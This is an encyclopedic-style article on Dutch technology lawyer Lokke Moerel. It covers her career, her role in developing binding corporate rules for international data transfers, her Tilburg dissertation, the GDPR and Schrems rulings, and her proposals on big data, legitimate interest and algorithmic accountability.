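# Lokke Moerel: Dutch technology lawyer, Tilburg professor and cyber security adviser

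## Education, law firms and public posts

Lokke Moerel (born 1965) is a Dutch lawyer who specialises in technology, privacy and cyber security. She works at the American law firm Morrison & Foerster and is professor of global ICT (information and communications technology) law at Tilburg University. She also sits on the Cyber Security Council, an independent body that advises the Dutch cabinet.

Moerel matters to technology law mainly for her work on binding corporate rules (BCR), the internal privacy codes that, once regulators approve them, allow a company group to send personal data from the EU to its own companies elsewhere. According to Tilburg University, she has led a working group of chief privacy officers from European multinationals since 2004. The group developed a set of such rules in consultation with the Dutch regulator, and the rules later received approval across the EU. She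 went on to write a doctorate and a textbook on the subject. Her work has since turned more to big data, AI and Europe's dependence on foreign technology. During the same years, she has advised both companies and the Dutch government.

### Data protection law in outline

Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, a customer number, or a record of a car's movements if somebody can link it to a driver. European law sets conditions for using this data, and a public regulator in each country, called a data protection authority, supervises how organisations use it.

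From 1995 to 2018, Europe's main data protection law was the Data Protection Directive. Each member state had to write the Directive into its own law, and they did so differently, so a company with offices in ten countries faced ten statutes and ten regulators. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it in May 2018 and applies directly throughout the EU. In a 2015 interview with Joris Rietbroek for the Dutch legal news site Advocatie, Moerel described the GDPR as one law for the whole of Europe, and she expected it to make advice across borders easier. That was roughly right, though national authorities still do most of the enforcing and member states can set some of their own rules, for example on employees' data.

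Multinationals also face difficulties outside the EU, as Advocatie explained in its report on Moerel's doctorate. They keep staff and customer records in central computer systems that all their branches can access, and an outside supplier may run those systems from India. Each country's laws are tied to its territory, but the data moves continuously. National privacy rules overlap and sometimes conflict, so Moerel thought it nearly impossible for a multinational to obey all of them.

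### From intellectual property to IT contracts

Moerel holds law degrees from Leiden and Cambridge, a postgraduate diploma in ICT law from Nijmegen and a doctorate from Tilburg, according to her current Morrison Foerster profile, *Lokke Moerel*. The Leiden degree gives her the Dutch title *meester*, which official documents abbreviate as "mr." before her name; it does not mean "Mister". She earned the doctorate in 2011, much later than the others, after more than twenty years in practice.

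Moerel joined De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek, a large Dutch commercial law firm, in 1989, according to *Ph.D. Lokke MOEREL*, a speaker's CV from European Forum Alpbach, an Austrian conference. She first worked in intellectual property, the law of patents, copyright and trade marks. The biography on her Tilburg University staff page lists IBM, Philips and Intel as her clients in this field, though outsiders can seldom check a law firm's client list.

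De Brauw made Moerel a partner in 1998. Tilburg University says she headed the firm's ICT department, while the Alpbach CV lists her as co-chair of the department in the Amsterdam office. She may have held these roles in different years.

From 2000 to 2002 she was a partner in the ICT department of Linklaters in London, where she led the teams for global licensing and for IT procurement and outsourcing. The work is mostly contracts:

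- In a licence, the owner of software or a patent lets somebody else use it for a fee and keeps the ownership.
- Procurement is the buying of systems and services, where the lawyer tries to settle beforehand what the supplier must deliver and what happens if the system does not work.
- In outsourcing, a company hands the running of its IT to a supplier, often for years. The contract then has to cover the quality of the service, liability for failures and the way back out.

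Outsourcing suppliers usually end up handling their clients' personnel and customer records, so work on IT contracts can lead a lawyer into data protection. Such contracts create the kind of arrangement Moerel later described in her doctorate, in which suppliers abroad look after data held in central systems.

She returned to De Brauw after London and stayed until 2015. The Alpbach CV also lists her as an arbitrator and registered mediator, since 2004 for the Dutch foundation that settles disputes over automation and since 2007 for the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright. An arbitrator makes a binding decision outside the courts, while a mediator helps the parties reach their own settlement.

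Moerel told Rietbroek that De Brauw had suited her because it left room for scholarship and encouraged its lawyers to think beyond their own field of law. She had picked up behavioural science, risk management and compliance there, and said she used all three when advising multinationals.

### Professor and practising lawyer

Tilburg University appointed Moerel professor of global ICT law in 2013. *Lokke Moerel appointed as Global ICT Law professor at Tilburg University*, published on the Eduaffairz blog that March, said she aimed to connect theory and practice. She wanted research to improve the legal solutions available to international organisations with cross-border ICT problems. She argued that because ICT has a globalising effect on society, lawyers can no longer approach a legal problem from the perspective of a single jurisdiction. She added that new technology often brings social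 and economic changes that put legal principles themselves under pressure, so she wanted different areas of law to work together with computing, economics, sociology and philosophy.

The chair is at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT), a research institute that then had about thirty staff. Moerel remained ICT partner at De Brauw. She gave her inaugural lecture, on big data, in February 2014.

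In the Netherlands, universities can appoint professors for a day or two a week, leaving them free to earn a living elsewhere. Law faculties often do this. Pels Rijcken, a law firm in The Hague, had four professors when Gerrit-Jan Zwenne received a chair in data protection at the Open University; the other three held chairs at universities in Utrecht, Amsterdam and Rotterdam. Tilburg appointed at least one De Brauw lawyer besides Moerel. A university release introduced Matthijs Nelemans, who was practising at the firm and had written his doctorate at Tilburg on market manipulation.

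Professors who also practise law bring in problems that an academic might not meet, but they also have clients. Moerel writes about what companies should be free to do with data and also advises companies on what they may do with it. Readers should know this, though it is no reason to dismiss her scholarship. Tilburg University openly lists her law practice, with its starting date, among the outside posts on her staff page.

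Her teaching has followed her practice. *Prof. Lokke Moerel*, her lecturer profile at the business school TIAS, lists her as co-director of two Tilburg courses for working professionals. She runs one, on cyber security and governance, with Freddy Dezeure. In the other, on AI and law, she teaches algorithmic accountability.

### The move to Morrison & Foerster

Moerel resigned her partnership at De Brauw at the end of 2014 because the work left too little time for reflection. She told Rietbroek that no rival firm had lured her away. She planned to take some time to consider what to do next, but Morrison & Foerster called within a month. The firm, which began in San Francisco and is now called Morrison Foerster, already knew her because she had hired it to help with a data breach that also affected the United States. Tilburg University gives 1 January 2015 as the start date of her new job.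 The firm announced her move on 2 February in *MoFo's Global Privacy Practice Expands In Europe* (2015), along with the arrival of her De Brauw colleague Alex van der Wolk.

Van der Wolk became a partner and Moerel became "senior of counsel". American firms usually give the title "of counsel" to an experienced lawyer who has a lasting tie to the firm but is neither a partner nor a junior on the way to partnership, though its meaning varies from firm to firm. Moerel said that she could have been a partner but did not want to be. She wanted only the strategic part of each project, and left the contracts, policy documents and implementation to others. She also had reservations about the hours that American firms expect partners to work. The firm said in its announcement that the role would also allow her to go on teaching. Her outside posts were another factor, as she had just become chair of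 the supervisory board of the Dutch branch of the World Wildlife Fund.

She gave Rietbroek an example of what "strategic" means here. Some multinationals want to fit their company cars with small devices that send data to a central platform and report worn parts or accidents. The drivers may live in eighty countries. Analysing each country's privacy law separately would never produce a single platform, because the laws differ too much. The lawyer instead looks for what the laws have in common, helps design a system that fits about 90 per cent of them, and adjusts it for the few remaining countries.

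In the same interview she expected security breaches to bring a great deal of work. Once the law obliged companies to tell people that their data had leaked, those people could sue, and the coming GDPR would also let regulators impose heavy fines. She put the fines at 2 per cent of worldwide turnover; the final law allows up to 4 per cent for the most serious infringements. According to TIAS, she spends much of her time helping global companies prepare for and respond to cyber incidents and deal with regulators' investigations in several countries. This work requires finding out quickly whose data is gone and which authorities must be told, because the GDPR normally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator once it knows of a breach.

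In 2015, Morrison & Foerster attached Moerel to its Berlin office, although she often travelled to Brussels, London and the American headquarters of the internet companies she advised. At the time, she did not think a Dutch office was a priority for the firm. TU Wien's undated profile, *Lokke Moerel*, places her in Brussels. In January 2025, Morrison Foerster (2025) announced an Amsterdam office led by Van der Wolk, with Moerel among its first three lawyers. She now works from there.

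Best Lawyers, a directory that ranks lawyers by peer votes, lists Moerel as recognised since 2008 and still places her under Berlin for 2025. The firm also cites a recommendation for privacy and data security in the 2024 edition of The Legal 500, another directory.

### Current posts

Morrison Foerster now describes her as an adviser to boards, governments and regulators on AI, cyber resilience and digital dependence, and as lead adviser to GPT-NL, a Dutch project to build a large language model under Dutch control. Much of her public role consists of serving on boards and committees. Profiles of her were written at different times and often disagree about these posts, so the appointing bodies' own records are more reliable.

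Moerel's most formal appointment is to the Corporate Governance Code Monitoring Committee, which looks after the Dutch Corporate Governance Code. The Code contains principles for how listed companies divide power between the management board, the supervisory board that oversees it, and the shareholders. According to the committee, the Code works by "comply or explain", meaning that a company either applies a provision or gives its reasons in the management report for departing from it. Six organisations support the Code, including the stock exchange Euronext, a trade union federation, an employers' confederation and investor bodies. The Code is self-regulation with public backing, a combination Moerel had already defended in privacy law.

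The committee checks at least once a year how far companies follow the Code, compares it with practice abroad, looks for gaps and reports to the government. It gained some independence in 2024. Staatscourant's *Instellingsbesluit Monitoring Commissie Corporate Governance Code* (2024), a decree in the Dutch government gazette, allows it to revise the Code on its own initiative if it gives reasons. Members serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions. The ministry estimates that an ordinary member spends about three hours a week on the work.

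The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, then the Dutch economics ministry, first appointed Moerel to it for four years from January 2019. Her second four-year term began on 17 March 2025, according to Staatscourant's *Besluit van de Minister van Economische Zaken houdende benoeming van leden* (2025).

The new committee promptly added a risk management statement to the Code, which companies must now include in their management reports, as her old firm, De Brauw, reported in *New Monitoring Committee adds risk management statement to Corporate Governance Code* (2025). The six supporting organisations had asked for the statement. The committee published its first monitoring report in December 2025. De Brauw's *Monitoring report on 2024 compliance with Dutch Corporate Governance Code published* (2025) says that compliance had declined, which the committee attributed to the stricter reporting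 requirements of the 2022 Code. The committee had also begun to monitor Dutch companies listed abroad, which scored lower.

Since 1 January 2023 Moerel has chaired the Netherlands Atlantic Association, a foundation that organises public debate on transatlantic security with subsidies from the foreign and defence ministries. Her law firm still lists her as chair. In the foreword to the association's *2023 Annual report* (2024), she and its director, Anna van Zoest, put US-Chinese competition over semiconductors, digital espionage and the resilience of critical digital infrastructure on its agenda. In 2023 the association also organised a session on the ethics of AI in warfare at an international summit on military AI.

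Moerel sits on the supervisory board of the Dutch Security TechFund, which the venture capital firm TIN Capital set up in 2018 to invest in cyber security companies. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that she filled the vacancy left by the lawyer Johan Kleyn, who died in 2024, and that she would concentrate on legal matters and compliance. She holds this seat while also advising the cabinet on cyber security.

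Moerel gives advice through the Cyber Security Council (Cyber Security Raad), whose page *Mw. prof. mr. E.M.L. (Lokke) Moerel* lists her as a member for the scientific sector. She is also on the advisory board of Security Delta, a network of security companies, public bodies and research institutions around The Hague. The board's members meet three times a year and serve in a personal capacity, according to Security Delta's *HSD Advisory Board Welcomes Four New Members*. Her firm's profile lists advisory roles at the Dutch AI Coalition and at NOREA, the association of IT auditors.

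## Binding corporate rules: from a newspaper article to a doctorate

Under the Data Protection Directive, a company could send personal data freely within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It could not normally send the data to a country outside the area that lacked an adequate level of protection, and the European Commission had recognised only a few countries as adequate. This restriction also applied to transfers within a company group, so a Dutch subsidiary that kept its staff records in a system at the American head office was exporting personal data.

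The ban had exceptions, but none suited a multinational. A company could ask people for consent, but regulators presumed that employees cannot freely refuse their employer. Otherwise it had to provide its own safeguards, and the Commission had published standard contractual clauses for this, which are model contracts that the sender and recipient of the data both sign.

The number of contracts grows quickly. For example, a group might have 10 companies in Europe and 20 in countries without adequate protection, all using one personnel system. Each European company shares data with each of the 20, so the group needs up to 10 × 20 = 200 contracts. It needs ten more if it buys another company in India, and it may have to revise them all if it starts to store a new kind of data. With binding corporate rules, the 30 companies instead commit themselves to one shared code.

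### The bank and the newspaper article

In her dissertation, *Binding Corporate Rules*, Moerel (2011) traced the idea to a job that failed. In 1999 a large, unnamed American bank moved the staff and customer records of all its branches into one system in the United States. The London law firm where she then worked had to arrange the contracts between the bank's companies and collect permits country by country. After four years the lawyers had still not met all the formalities. Some regulators never issued a permit, and some never replied. By then the bank had added new data and new applications, such as online performance reviews, so the contracts were also out of date.

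Moerel thought that in the client's place she would not repeat the exercise. Outside lawyers had done all the work without the bank's involvement, and the result was "paper compliance". The contracts gave employees and customers rights, but nobody had to publish them, so few would ever have learned of them.

In the same years, multinationals asked her to check their worldwide privacy policies against European law. The policies set rules for how staff handled personal data and created a complaints procedure. Her corrections changed what the companies did, at a fraction of the cost. Complaints went up, which she took as a good sign because people had probably not been pursuing their complaints before.

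She proposed using such policies in place of the contracts, first at conferences and then, on 3 April 2003, in the Dutch financial press. Her article gave the example of a car manufacturer that shares customer data with its subsidiaries to decide who gets tickets for Wimbledon. Even a slightly multinational company could need hundreds of contracts to share data like this, which she called "madness". An internal code could give employees and customers the same rights against the foreign companies as they had under their own law.

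The next day, Peter Hustinx, the head of the Dutch data protection authority, invited her firm and five of its clients to talk, by Moerel's account. The clients were Philips, Shell, AkzoNobel, Sara Lee and Heineken. ING, Schlumberger, DSM and Aegon joined later, which may be why a footnote elsewhere in the dissertation refers to ten companies. The working group met regularly for a year and completed a template code for employee data in June 2004.

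During the talks the regulator agreed not to pursue these companies for breaking the rules on internal transfers. Moerel defended this as practical because it let the companies spend their time on audits, training and other tools that a working code needs. It was also a considerable favour to them, and competitors outside the talks had no such assurance. She mentions no employee or consumer representatives in the group.

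Most of this story rests on her own account. *Book Reviews* (2012), published by the British Society for Computers and Law, offers some support, crediting her with working with the Dutch commissioner in the discussions that led to the template. However, the reviewer gives no source and may have relied on her book.

She was probably one of several people behind binding corporate rules (BCR). The Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body of EU data protection authorities, adopted its first opinion on them on 3 June 2003, two months after her article, and such opinions usually take longer than that to prepare. When regulators from six countries met three multinationals in Berlin in May 2004 to compare experiences, the companies furthest ahead were Philips, General Electric and DaimlerChrysler, and only Philips belonged to the Dutch group. Her clearest contribution seems to be turning a general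 idea into a text that companies could adopt.

### How the rules work

A group cannot simply declare its privacy policy to be binding corporate rules. In 2011 Moerel described the approval procedure roughly as follows:

1. The group drafts its code and proposes a lead authority, normally the regulator in the country of its European headquarters. A group based elsewhere makes one of its European companies responsible.
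2. The lead authority reviews the draft, discusses changes with the group and gives informal approval. One or two other authorities then comment.
3. The group consults its works councils, the bodies that represent employees, and its board adopts the code.
4. The lead authority gives formal approval, and the other authorities in a mutual recognition scheme accept the decision without a new review.

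By 2011, 19 countries had joined the scheme. Elsewhere a corporate group still had to persuade each regulator separately, and some countries added demands of their own. Belgium required a royal decree. Hungary wanted consent from everyone whose data was involved. Hamburg asked for standard contractual clauses on top of the BCR, although companies adopted BCR to avoid those clauses. Estonia, Greece and Romania refused to recognise BCR.

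The code must bind every company in the group and its employees, usually through internal agreements and employment contracts. The group must appoint privacy officers, train staff and carry out audits, and the authorities can see the results. The people whose data the group holds must also be able to enforce the code.

Suppose a Brazilian employee's file leaks from a computer centre in India run by an American company in the group. Under a code that covers all the group's data, she complains to her Brazilian employer in Portuguese, without having to find out which company was at fault. Her employer passes the complaint through the group's procedure and has it translated. If the answer does not satisfy her, she can go to the lead authority in Europe or to the courts of that authority's country, and the European headquarters is liable for compensation.

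The Working Party also put the burden of proof on the headquarters. Companies objected that they could hardly prove that something had not happened. In practice, lead authorities let companies require the individual to first show damage and facts that make a breach likely. A group may also limit its code to data from Europe, in which case the code does not protect the Brazilian employee. Moerel reported that most groups covered all their data, partly because it was hard to explain to staff why only some of them were protected.

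### The dissertation and the book

Moerel defended the dissertation at Tilburg on 19 September 2011. The university's record, *Binding corporate rules* (2011), lists Corien Prins as her supervisor. The volume has 599 pages, including template codes for employee and customer data that carry De Brauw's copyright notice.

Its first part covers the reach of the Data Protection Directive, which regulators interpreted inconsistently. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, had offices in several member states. Moerel read the Directive as making all those states' laws apply to SWIFT's central data processing, but the Working Party applied only Belgian law. Yet the Working Party stretched the Directive to cover foreign websites, by counting a visitor's computer as a site's "equipment" in the EU once the site had placed a cookie on it. Moerel found both results understandable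 but incompatible with each other and with the Directive's drafting history.

The second part deals with BCR. She tested two hypotheses in each part:

1. The rules on when the Directive applies differ between countries, leave some data unprotected and in other cases claim a reach that nobody can enforce. She concluded that this was correct.
2. The rules on which authority or court may act are uniform enough and leave no gaps in enforcement, but give people no meaningful redress in practice. She was right about redress but found that the rules were not uniform enough.
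3. BCR can do better than laws tied to national territory, both in closing gaps in protection and enforcement and in regulating transfers. She concluded that they can.
4. BCR as they then stood did not meet the standards of private international law, corporate accountability, legitimate rule-making and corporate social responsibility well enough for worldwide acceptance. She concluded that this was correct too.

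Her answer to the third hypothesis depends heavily on reforms that had not happened. BCR close the gaps if they cover all of a group's data, if people can enforce them and if a group may choose one country's law and courts for every complaint. She found the last condition uncertain. Private international law, which decides whose law and courts govern a cross-border dispute, gives employees and consumers protection that a company cannot remove by choosing another country's law. She proposed drafting BCR as a supplement that applies only where it offers more protection than national law, and her templates follow this design.

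The dissertation makes five recommendations to EU legislators in its first part and 19 in its second. Moerel wanted the law to recognise BCR and every member state to accept the lead authority's approval. She also wanted groups with BCR to report on compliance in their annual reports, and authorities to publish the codes they approve. Her boldest proposal was that BCR should replace the member states' data protection laws for any group that adopts them. This would have given companies a strong reason to adopt them, but also made a negotiated company code the main source of people's rights.

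She wrote that data protection rules should be judged by whether they protect people in practice, but left empirical research on this out of her dissertation. Her evidence for BCR comes mainly from her experience with clients, including the rise in complaints, which could also mean that more was going wrong. She was carrying out a case study on the effectiveness of BCR for a research programme of the Hague Institute for the Internationalisation of Law, which expected its final report in December 2012.

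Oxford University Press published the book version, *Binding Corporate Rules: Corporate Self-Regulation of Global Data Transfers*, in July 2012. SCL's reviewer called it a leading text and nearly indispensable for academics working on data protection. The reviewer noted that Moerel saw binding corporate rules as the main global solution but had not overlooked their faults. The reviewer's two small complaints were that the English did not always flow and that five months had passed between the last update and publication, a long time for practising lawyers.

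That month Moerel also argued on the publisher's blog that BCR had become a model for data protection generally. The Commission's proposal for what became the GDPR required companies to run a privacy programme and be able to demonstrate it to regulators. She found that these duties overlapped almost completely with the BCR requirements and thought the work on BCR had probably inspired them. Since a BCR programme usually took at least two years to introduce, she advised companies to start at once, which was reasonable but also in the commercial interest of a law firm that sold such programmes.

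### Can companies regulate a fundamental right?

Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so self-regulation is controversial. In 2003 the EU institutions agreed not to use self-regulation, or regulation shared with private parties, where fundamental rights were at stake. The worry is that a company writing its own rules will weigh other people's rights against its own interests, and that those people may have no constitutional claim against a private party.

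Moerel replied that the objection rests on the outdated assumption that only the state threatens people's rights. Some multinationals now have as much power over people's lives as states do, and courts in many countries have applied human rights in disputes between private parties. European data protection law had also bound companies from the start. She added that the press and the churches largely regulate themselves, in some countries with constitutional protection. In her view, self-regulation is acceptable if legislation sets the framework and courts can review the outcome.

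The argument about existing legal duties is strong, because a company with BCR must still obey the law. The comparison with the press is weaker, because countries let the press regulate itself to protect it from government interference, and a company has no similar freedom to defend against its own employees. Moerel also conceded that the framework she considered necessary did not yet exist, since the Directive did not mention BCR and the Working Party's opinions were not binding.

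She criticised how those opinions had come about. Thirty business representatives and one consumer organisation attended the Working Party's public hearing on BCR. Although she had represented companies in the early talks, she concluded that the Working Party had not involved employees and consumers enough and that there was a risk of "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. She proposed that legislators or regulators consult these groups when setting the general requirements. She did not want customers' organisations involved in each approval because she thought this would duplicate the work.

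The American law professor Dennis Hirsch, in *In Search of the Holy Grail*, accepted that national laws fit global data flows badly and that enforceable codes could help. But he objected to each company writing its own, because most companies cannot afford to, regulators have to examine the codes one by one, and outside groups cannot keep track of them all. He preferred one code for a whole industry.

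The dissertation supports part of his case. Moerel reported that lead authorities lacked the staff to handle even a few applications and already had a backlog. But it also gives good reason to doubt his alternative. The Directive had encouraged industry codes since 1995, yet by 2011 only a federation of direct marketers and the airlines' association IATA had obtained approval for one at European level. An industry code is cheaper for each company, but competitors first have to agree on it. A company can also fit its own code to its systems and staff, which is what had made the privacy policies of Moerel's early clients useful.

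### The GDPR and the Schrems rulings

The GDPR gave BCR the legal basis they had lacked. They are now one of the tools for sending data abroad, along with adequacy decisions and contracts. *Unlocking the Potential of Binding Corporate Rules (BCRs) in Health Data Transfers* (2024) examines these tools for medical data. Article 47 requires a code that binds every member of the group and gives people enforceable rights. It also keeps the main elements of the earlier system, including audits, training, a complaints procedure and the liability of a European company for breaches elsewhere. Several of Moerel's other recommendations became law, but the more radical ones did not.

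| Recommendation in the dissertation | Position under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Replace the Directive with a regulation | Adopted |
| Recognise BCR and define the main requirements | Adopted in Articles 46 and 47 |
| Make all member states accept the lead authority's approval | Largely adopted; the European Data Protection Board first gives an opinion |
| Abolish the general duty to notify regulators of data processing | Adopted; most companies keep their own records instead |
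| Let a group choose the lead authority's law and courts for all complaints | Not adopted; people can complain and sue where they live |
| Let BCR replace data protection law within the group | Not adopted; the GDPR continues to apply in full |
| Require reporting on BCR in annual reports | Not adopted |

It is hard to say how much of this was Moerel's doing. She listed which of her recommendations overlapped with those of the Working Party, the Commission and others, and legal recognition of BCR had wide support. The Commission had already announced in November 2010 that it would improve the procedure.

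The next difficulty was foreign governments' access to data. In October 2015, in a case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, an arrangement that let American companies receive European data if they promised to follow certain principles. American authorities could demand the data despite those promises, and Europeans had no effective way to challenge this in court. BCR have the same weakness, though the ruling did not directly concern them, because a company's code cannot bind a foreign intelligence service.

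The dissertation had excluded data flows between companies and public authorities as a separate subject. But the BCR requirements it describes obliged a group company to be open about any national law that prevented it from following the code, and to consult the lead authority if in doubt. This helps only if the company is allowed to disclose the conflict and the regulator can act on it.

In July 2020 the Court struck down Safe Harbour's successor, Privacy Shield, in a second Schrems case. It upheld standard contractual clauses, provided the sender checks whether the law of the receiving country allows the recipient to comply with them. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, applies the same condition to BCR. A group must therefore study the laws of each destination and, where necessary, add protection such as encryption or stop the transfer. This brings back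 some of the country-by-country work that a single code was meant to avoid.

Contracts have become easier to use. Under the GDPR, companies that adopt the standard clauses unchanged no longer need a separate permit, a requirement the bank's lawyers had been unable to manage. Since 2021 the clauses have included an optional provision that lets new parties join an existing contract. BCR still give a group one set of working rules and an approval it can show to customers, but they save less paperwork than they did in 2003.

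At first, only a small number of large groups used BCR. In April 2011 the Working Party listed 15 groups with approved codes, and a few months earlier 46 applications were in progress across the EU. Moerel considered this very low. Approved codes now appear in a public register, linked from the European Data Protection Board's *Binding corporate rules* page.

Moerel says that at a Brussels conference in October 2006 she became the first to propose binding corporate rules for processors, which are companies that handle personal data for clients, for example by running their payroll. Regulators are still working on these rules. The European Data Protection Board published draft recommendations on their approval and content on 15 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board published draft Recommendations 1/2026* (2026).

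## The Tilburg chair: from big data to AI

Moerel's dissertation was mainly about how a multinational could follow European data protection law everywhere it operated. In her inaugural lecture at Tilburg on 14 February 2014, while the EU was negotiating the GDPR, she asked whether the rules themselves still suited the way companies used data. Tilburg University published the lecture as *Big Data Protection* (2014).

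### The inaugural lecture

Part of her argument applies to any technology. Lawmakers can still steer a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, people and companies depend on it, and changing it is difficult and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

Big data was still at an early stage. Researchers used to start with a question and collect data to answer it. With big data, software searches a large collection for patterns that nobody specified beforehand, and a pattern can be useful even if nobody knows its cause. Moerel later gave an example in *Purpose or Interest*, a guest post for the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. Alex Pentland's research at MIT had shown that a phone's movements and calls can reveal that its owner has flu before the owner notices.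 The correlation is enough for a prediction, although it does not explain why sick people move and call differently.

European law is a poor fit for this way of working. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must state a specific purpose before it collects personal data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible one. It may collect only what that purpose requires. If it relies on consent, people must know what they are agreeing to. But a company looking for unknown patterns cannot say in advance what it will find, and it has a reason to collect as much data as possible.

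The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that Moerel thought the draft GDPR would hold back innovation for this reason. She wanted a more American, harm-based approach, in which companies would need consent only if their use of the data harmed people.

She used cookies, the small files that websites place on visitors' devices, as her example. European rules require consent for most of them, so a site may have to ask for consent both to count its visitors and to track them across the internet. People soon click "OK" to both. A rule based on harm would allow the counting and restrict the tracking. The Netherlands moved slightly in this direction in 2015 by exempting cookies with little effect on privacy from the consent requirement.

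She argued that stricter duties to inform people and obtain their consent would not give them more control. She recommended that the law instead require companies to have a legitimate interest in using the data that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. This is more cautious than a purely harm-based system because companies must justify even harmless uses.

### One test for all uses of data

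Moerel worked out this proposal with Corien Prins, who had supervised her doctorate. Their *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* (2016) limited the proposal to the private sector. They wrote the Dutch version, *Privacy voor de homo digitalis* (2016), for the Dutch lawyers' association.

The paper opens with an app that predicts who will catch the flu. A company might sell it to people who want to know which friends to avoid, or the World Health Organization might use it to contain a pandemic. Many people would accept the second use and distrust the first, even though the purpose is the same. Moerel and Prins concluded that people care less about the purpose than about whose interest it serves.

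They also thought purpose limitation no longer restricted companies much. A travel agent needs a customer's name and date of birth to book a flight, but not the customer's religion, so the purpose restricts what the agent may ask. But car insurers had begun to collect driving data through devices in cars and to develop new products from whatever correlations they found. When the analysis is itself the purpose, the company chooses that purpose and profits from it, so the rule restricts very little.

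Moerel and Prins criticized consent on practical grounds. They cited a World Economic Forum estimate that reading the privacy policies of every website a person visits would take about 250 hours a year. In a survey by TNO, a Dutch research institute, half of the respondents did not read privacy terms, and most of that half found them too long. Shorter notices do not solve this because, as their Tilburg colleague Koops (2014) pointed out, people understand less of what they accept when the consent procedure is simpler, while a fuller procedure is less convenient. Moerel and Prins called the result "mechanical proceduralism", in which companies inform people and collect their clicks without protecting them.

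They took their alternative from existing law. The Data Protection Directive already allowed companies to use data for a legitimate interest, as one of six legal grounds. Moerel and Prins wanted it to be the only ground, from the collection of data to its destruction. The test has three steps:

1. Does the company, or a third party, have a legitimate interest?
2. Is the use of data necessary for it, or would a less intrusive method do?
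3. Do the interests of the people concerned weigh more heavily?

The last step takes account of the sensitivity of the data, what people could reasonably expect, the balance of power and the company's safeguards. Consent would remain one factor in the decision but could no longer justify a use by itself. The same would apply to a contract with the customer. The authors said companies often wrongly invoked such contracts for uses that would fail the balancing test. In a later example, the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million in January 2023 in a case about using its contract with users to justify personalised advertising.

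The car insurer has a legitimate commercial interest in charging careful drivers less, and safer driving also benefits other road users. But if the device can calculate a score in the car and send only that, the insurer does not need a record of every journey. Such a record could show visits to a clinic or a mosque, and a driver who cannot afford ordinary insurance has little real choice. Collecting only the score would probably pass the test, especially if the insurer also offered a policy without the device. Keeping a record of every journey in the hope of inventing a product later would probably fail.

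### What the GDPR kept

The GDPR did not adopt the single test. It kept all six legal grounds, so valid consent can still be enough, and kept purpose limitation as a separate requirement. A company that wants to reuse data must normally check whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. That check covers the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences and the safeguards, so it overlaps a good deal with the third step above.

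An earlier draft from the Council, which represents the member states, had been closer to Moerel and Prins's position. It would have let a company reuse data even for an incompatible purpose if the company's legitimate interests outweighed those of the people concerned. The Article 29 Working Party and many civil society organisations feared that this would make purpose limitation meaningless. Moerel and Prins answered this objection in *On the Death of Purpose Limitation* in 2015, but the final law left the provision out.

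Moerel and Prins designed their test so that companies using it could also comply with the GDPR. The insurer could plausibly do so, provided it also writes down a specific purpose and respects drivers' right to object. Passing the test is not enough for the commercial flu app, because the GDPR has stricter rules for health data. An ordinary legitimate interest does not satisfy them, and the company would normally need explicit consent. Moerel and Prins considered these rules needlessly complicated, but a company that applied only their test to health data would still break the law.

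### Objections

The most obvious difficulty is that the company, which is hardly neutral, makes the first assessment. Moerel and Prins replied that the company already chooses its own purpose, and that under their test it would have to state its interest openly and show that it was legitimate. This is an improvement only if somebody checks, and a regulator needs more time to review a balance of interests than to see whether a company asked for consent.

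Even regulators and courts disagree about what is legitimate. The Dutch data protection authority fined the national tennis association €525,000 for selling members' details to sponsors, arguing that a purely commercial interest could not be legitimate. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could, as long as it was lawful. But the Court also said that the association could have asked its members first, which made it doubtful that selling the data without consent was necessary. Consent thus still mattered in the second step, the necessity test, much as Moerel and Prins had imagined.

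The proposal would also reduce individuals' control over their data, because under the single test other interests could outweigh a refusal of consent. Under the present law, refusing consent is sometimes enough to stop a use of data. Peter Hustinx, who had invited Moerel to talk about company codes in 2003, was by 2014 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU institutions. In a debate on big data and consent, he maintained that the requirements for valid consent and the other legal grounds applied to big data as they did to any other use of personal data (EDPS, 2014). He advised companies to invest in privacy when designing their projects.

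The two sides agreed on design. Moerel and Prins wanted to require companies to build privacy into their systems, and to extend the duty where appropriate to infrastructure suppliers, who have no stake in evading the rules. They did not think individuals could be the main enforcers of data protection, but giving people real control over their data would still count in a company's favour. This approach is reasonable for the many people who never read the terms, but less so for the few who read them and would refuse.

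Another worry was that companies would collect more data. Moerel and Prins cited a September 2015 letter from the head of the Dutch data protection authority as an example of the fear that protection would decline. They also cited the justice minister's reply, which rejected that fear. They explicitly opposed regulating only the use of data and leaving its collection free. Under such a system, they wrote, companies and governments might put monitoring devices on telecom networks because the data could be useful one day.

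This reply is incomplete, because a company can't weigh an interest without knowing roughly what it is, and a company exploring data for unknown patterns doesn't know that. "Developing new products" is as vague an interest as it is a purpose. Under the test, such a vague interest would have to count as weak and require strong safeguards, such as removing names and barring decisions about individuals during the exploration.

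A more basic legal objection is that purpose limitation and lawfulness are separate requirements, and a company must meet both. *Quo vadis purpose limitation* recalls that the GDPR's rule on reuse was criticised on this ground, and finds that the rule still weakens purpose limitation as an independent principle. The article concerns a Swedish dispute in which a builder's client wanted to use a staff register, kept for the tax authorities, as evidence of the hours worked. The workers had given their details for tax purposes, even if the client had a good reason to see the register. Under the single test, their expectations would be one factor among several, and a strong enough interest could override them.

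### Algorithmic accountability

In the Tilburg course AI and Law, Moerel teaches algorithmic accountability, the idea that an organisation must be able to explain and justify what its automated systems decide. The subject follows from her work on big data. If a model finds correlations but not causes, its owner may not know why the model rejected somebody.

A bank's model might refuse loans to people from certain postcodes. The postcodes may predict missed payments, but they may also stand in for ethnic origin, which the bank never put into the model. Accountability requires the bank to test for this before it uses the model, document the results and have somebody with the authority to correct a decision.

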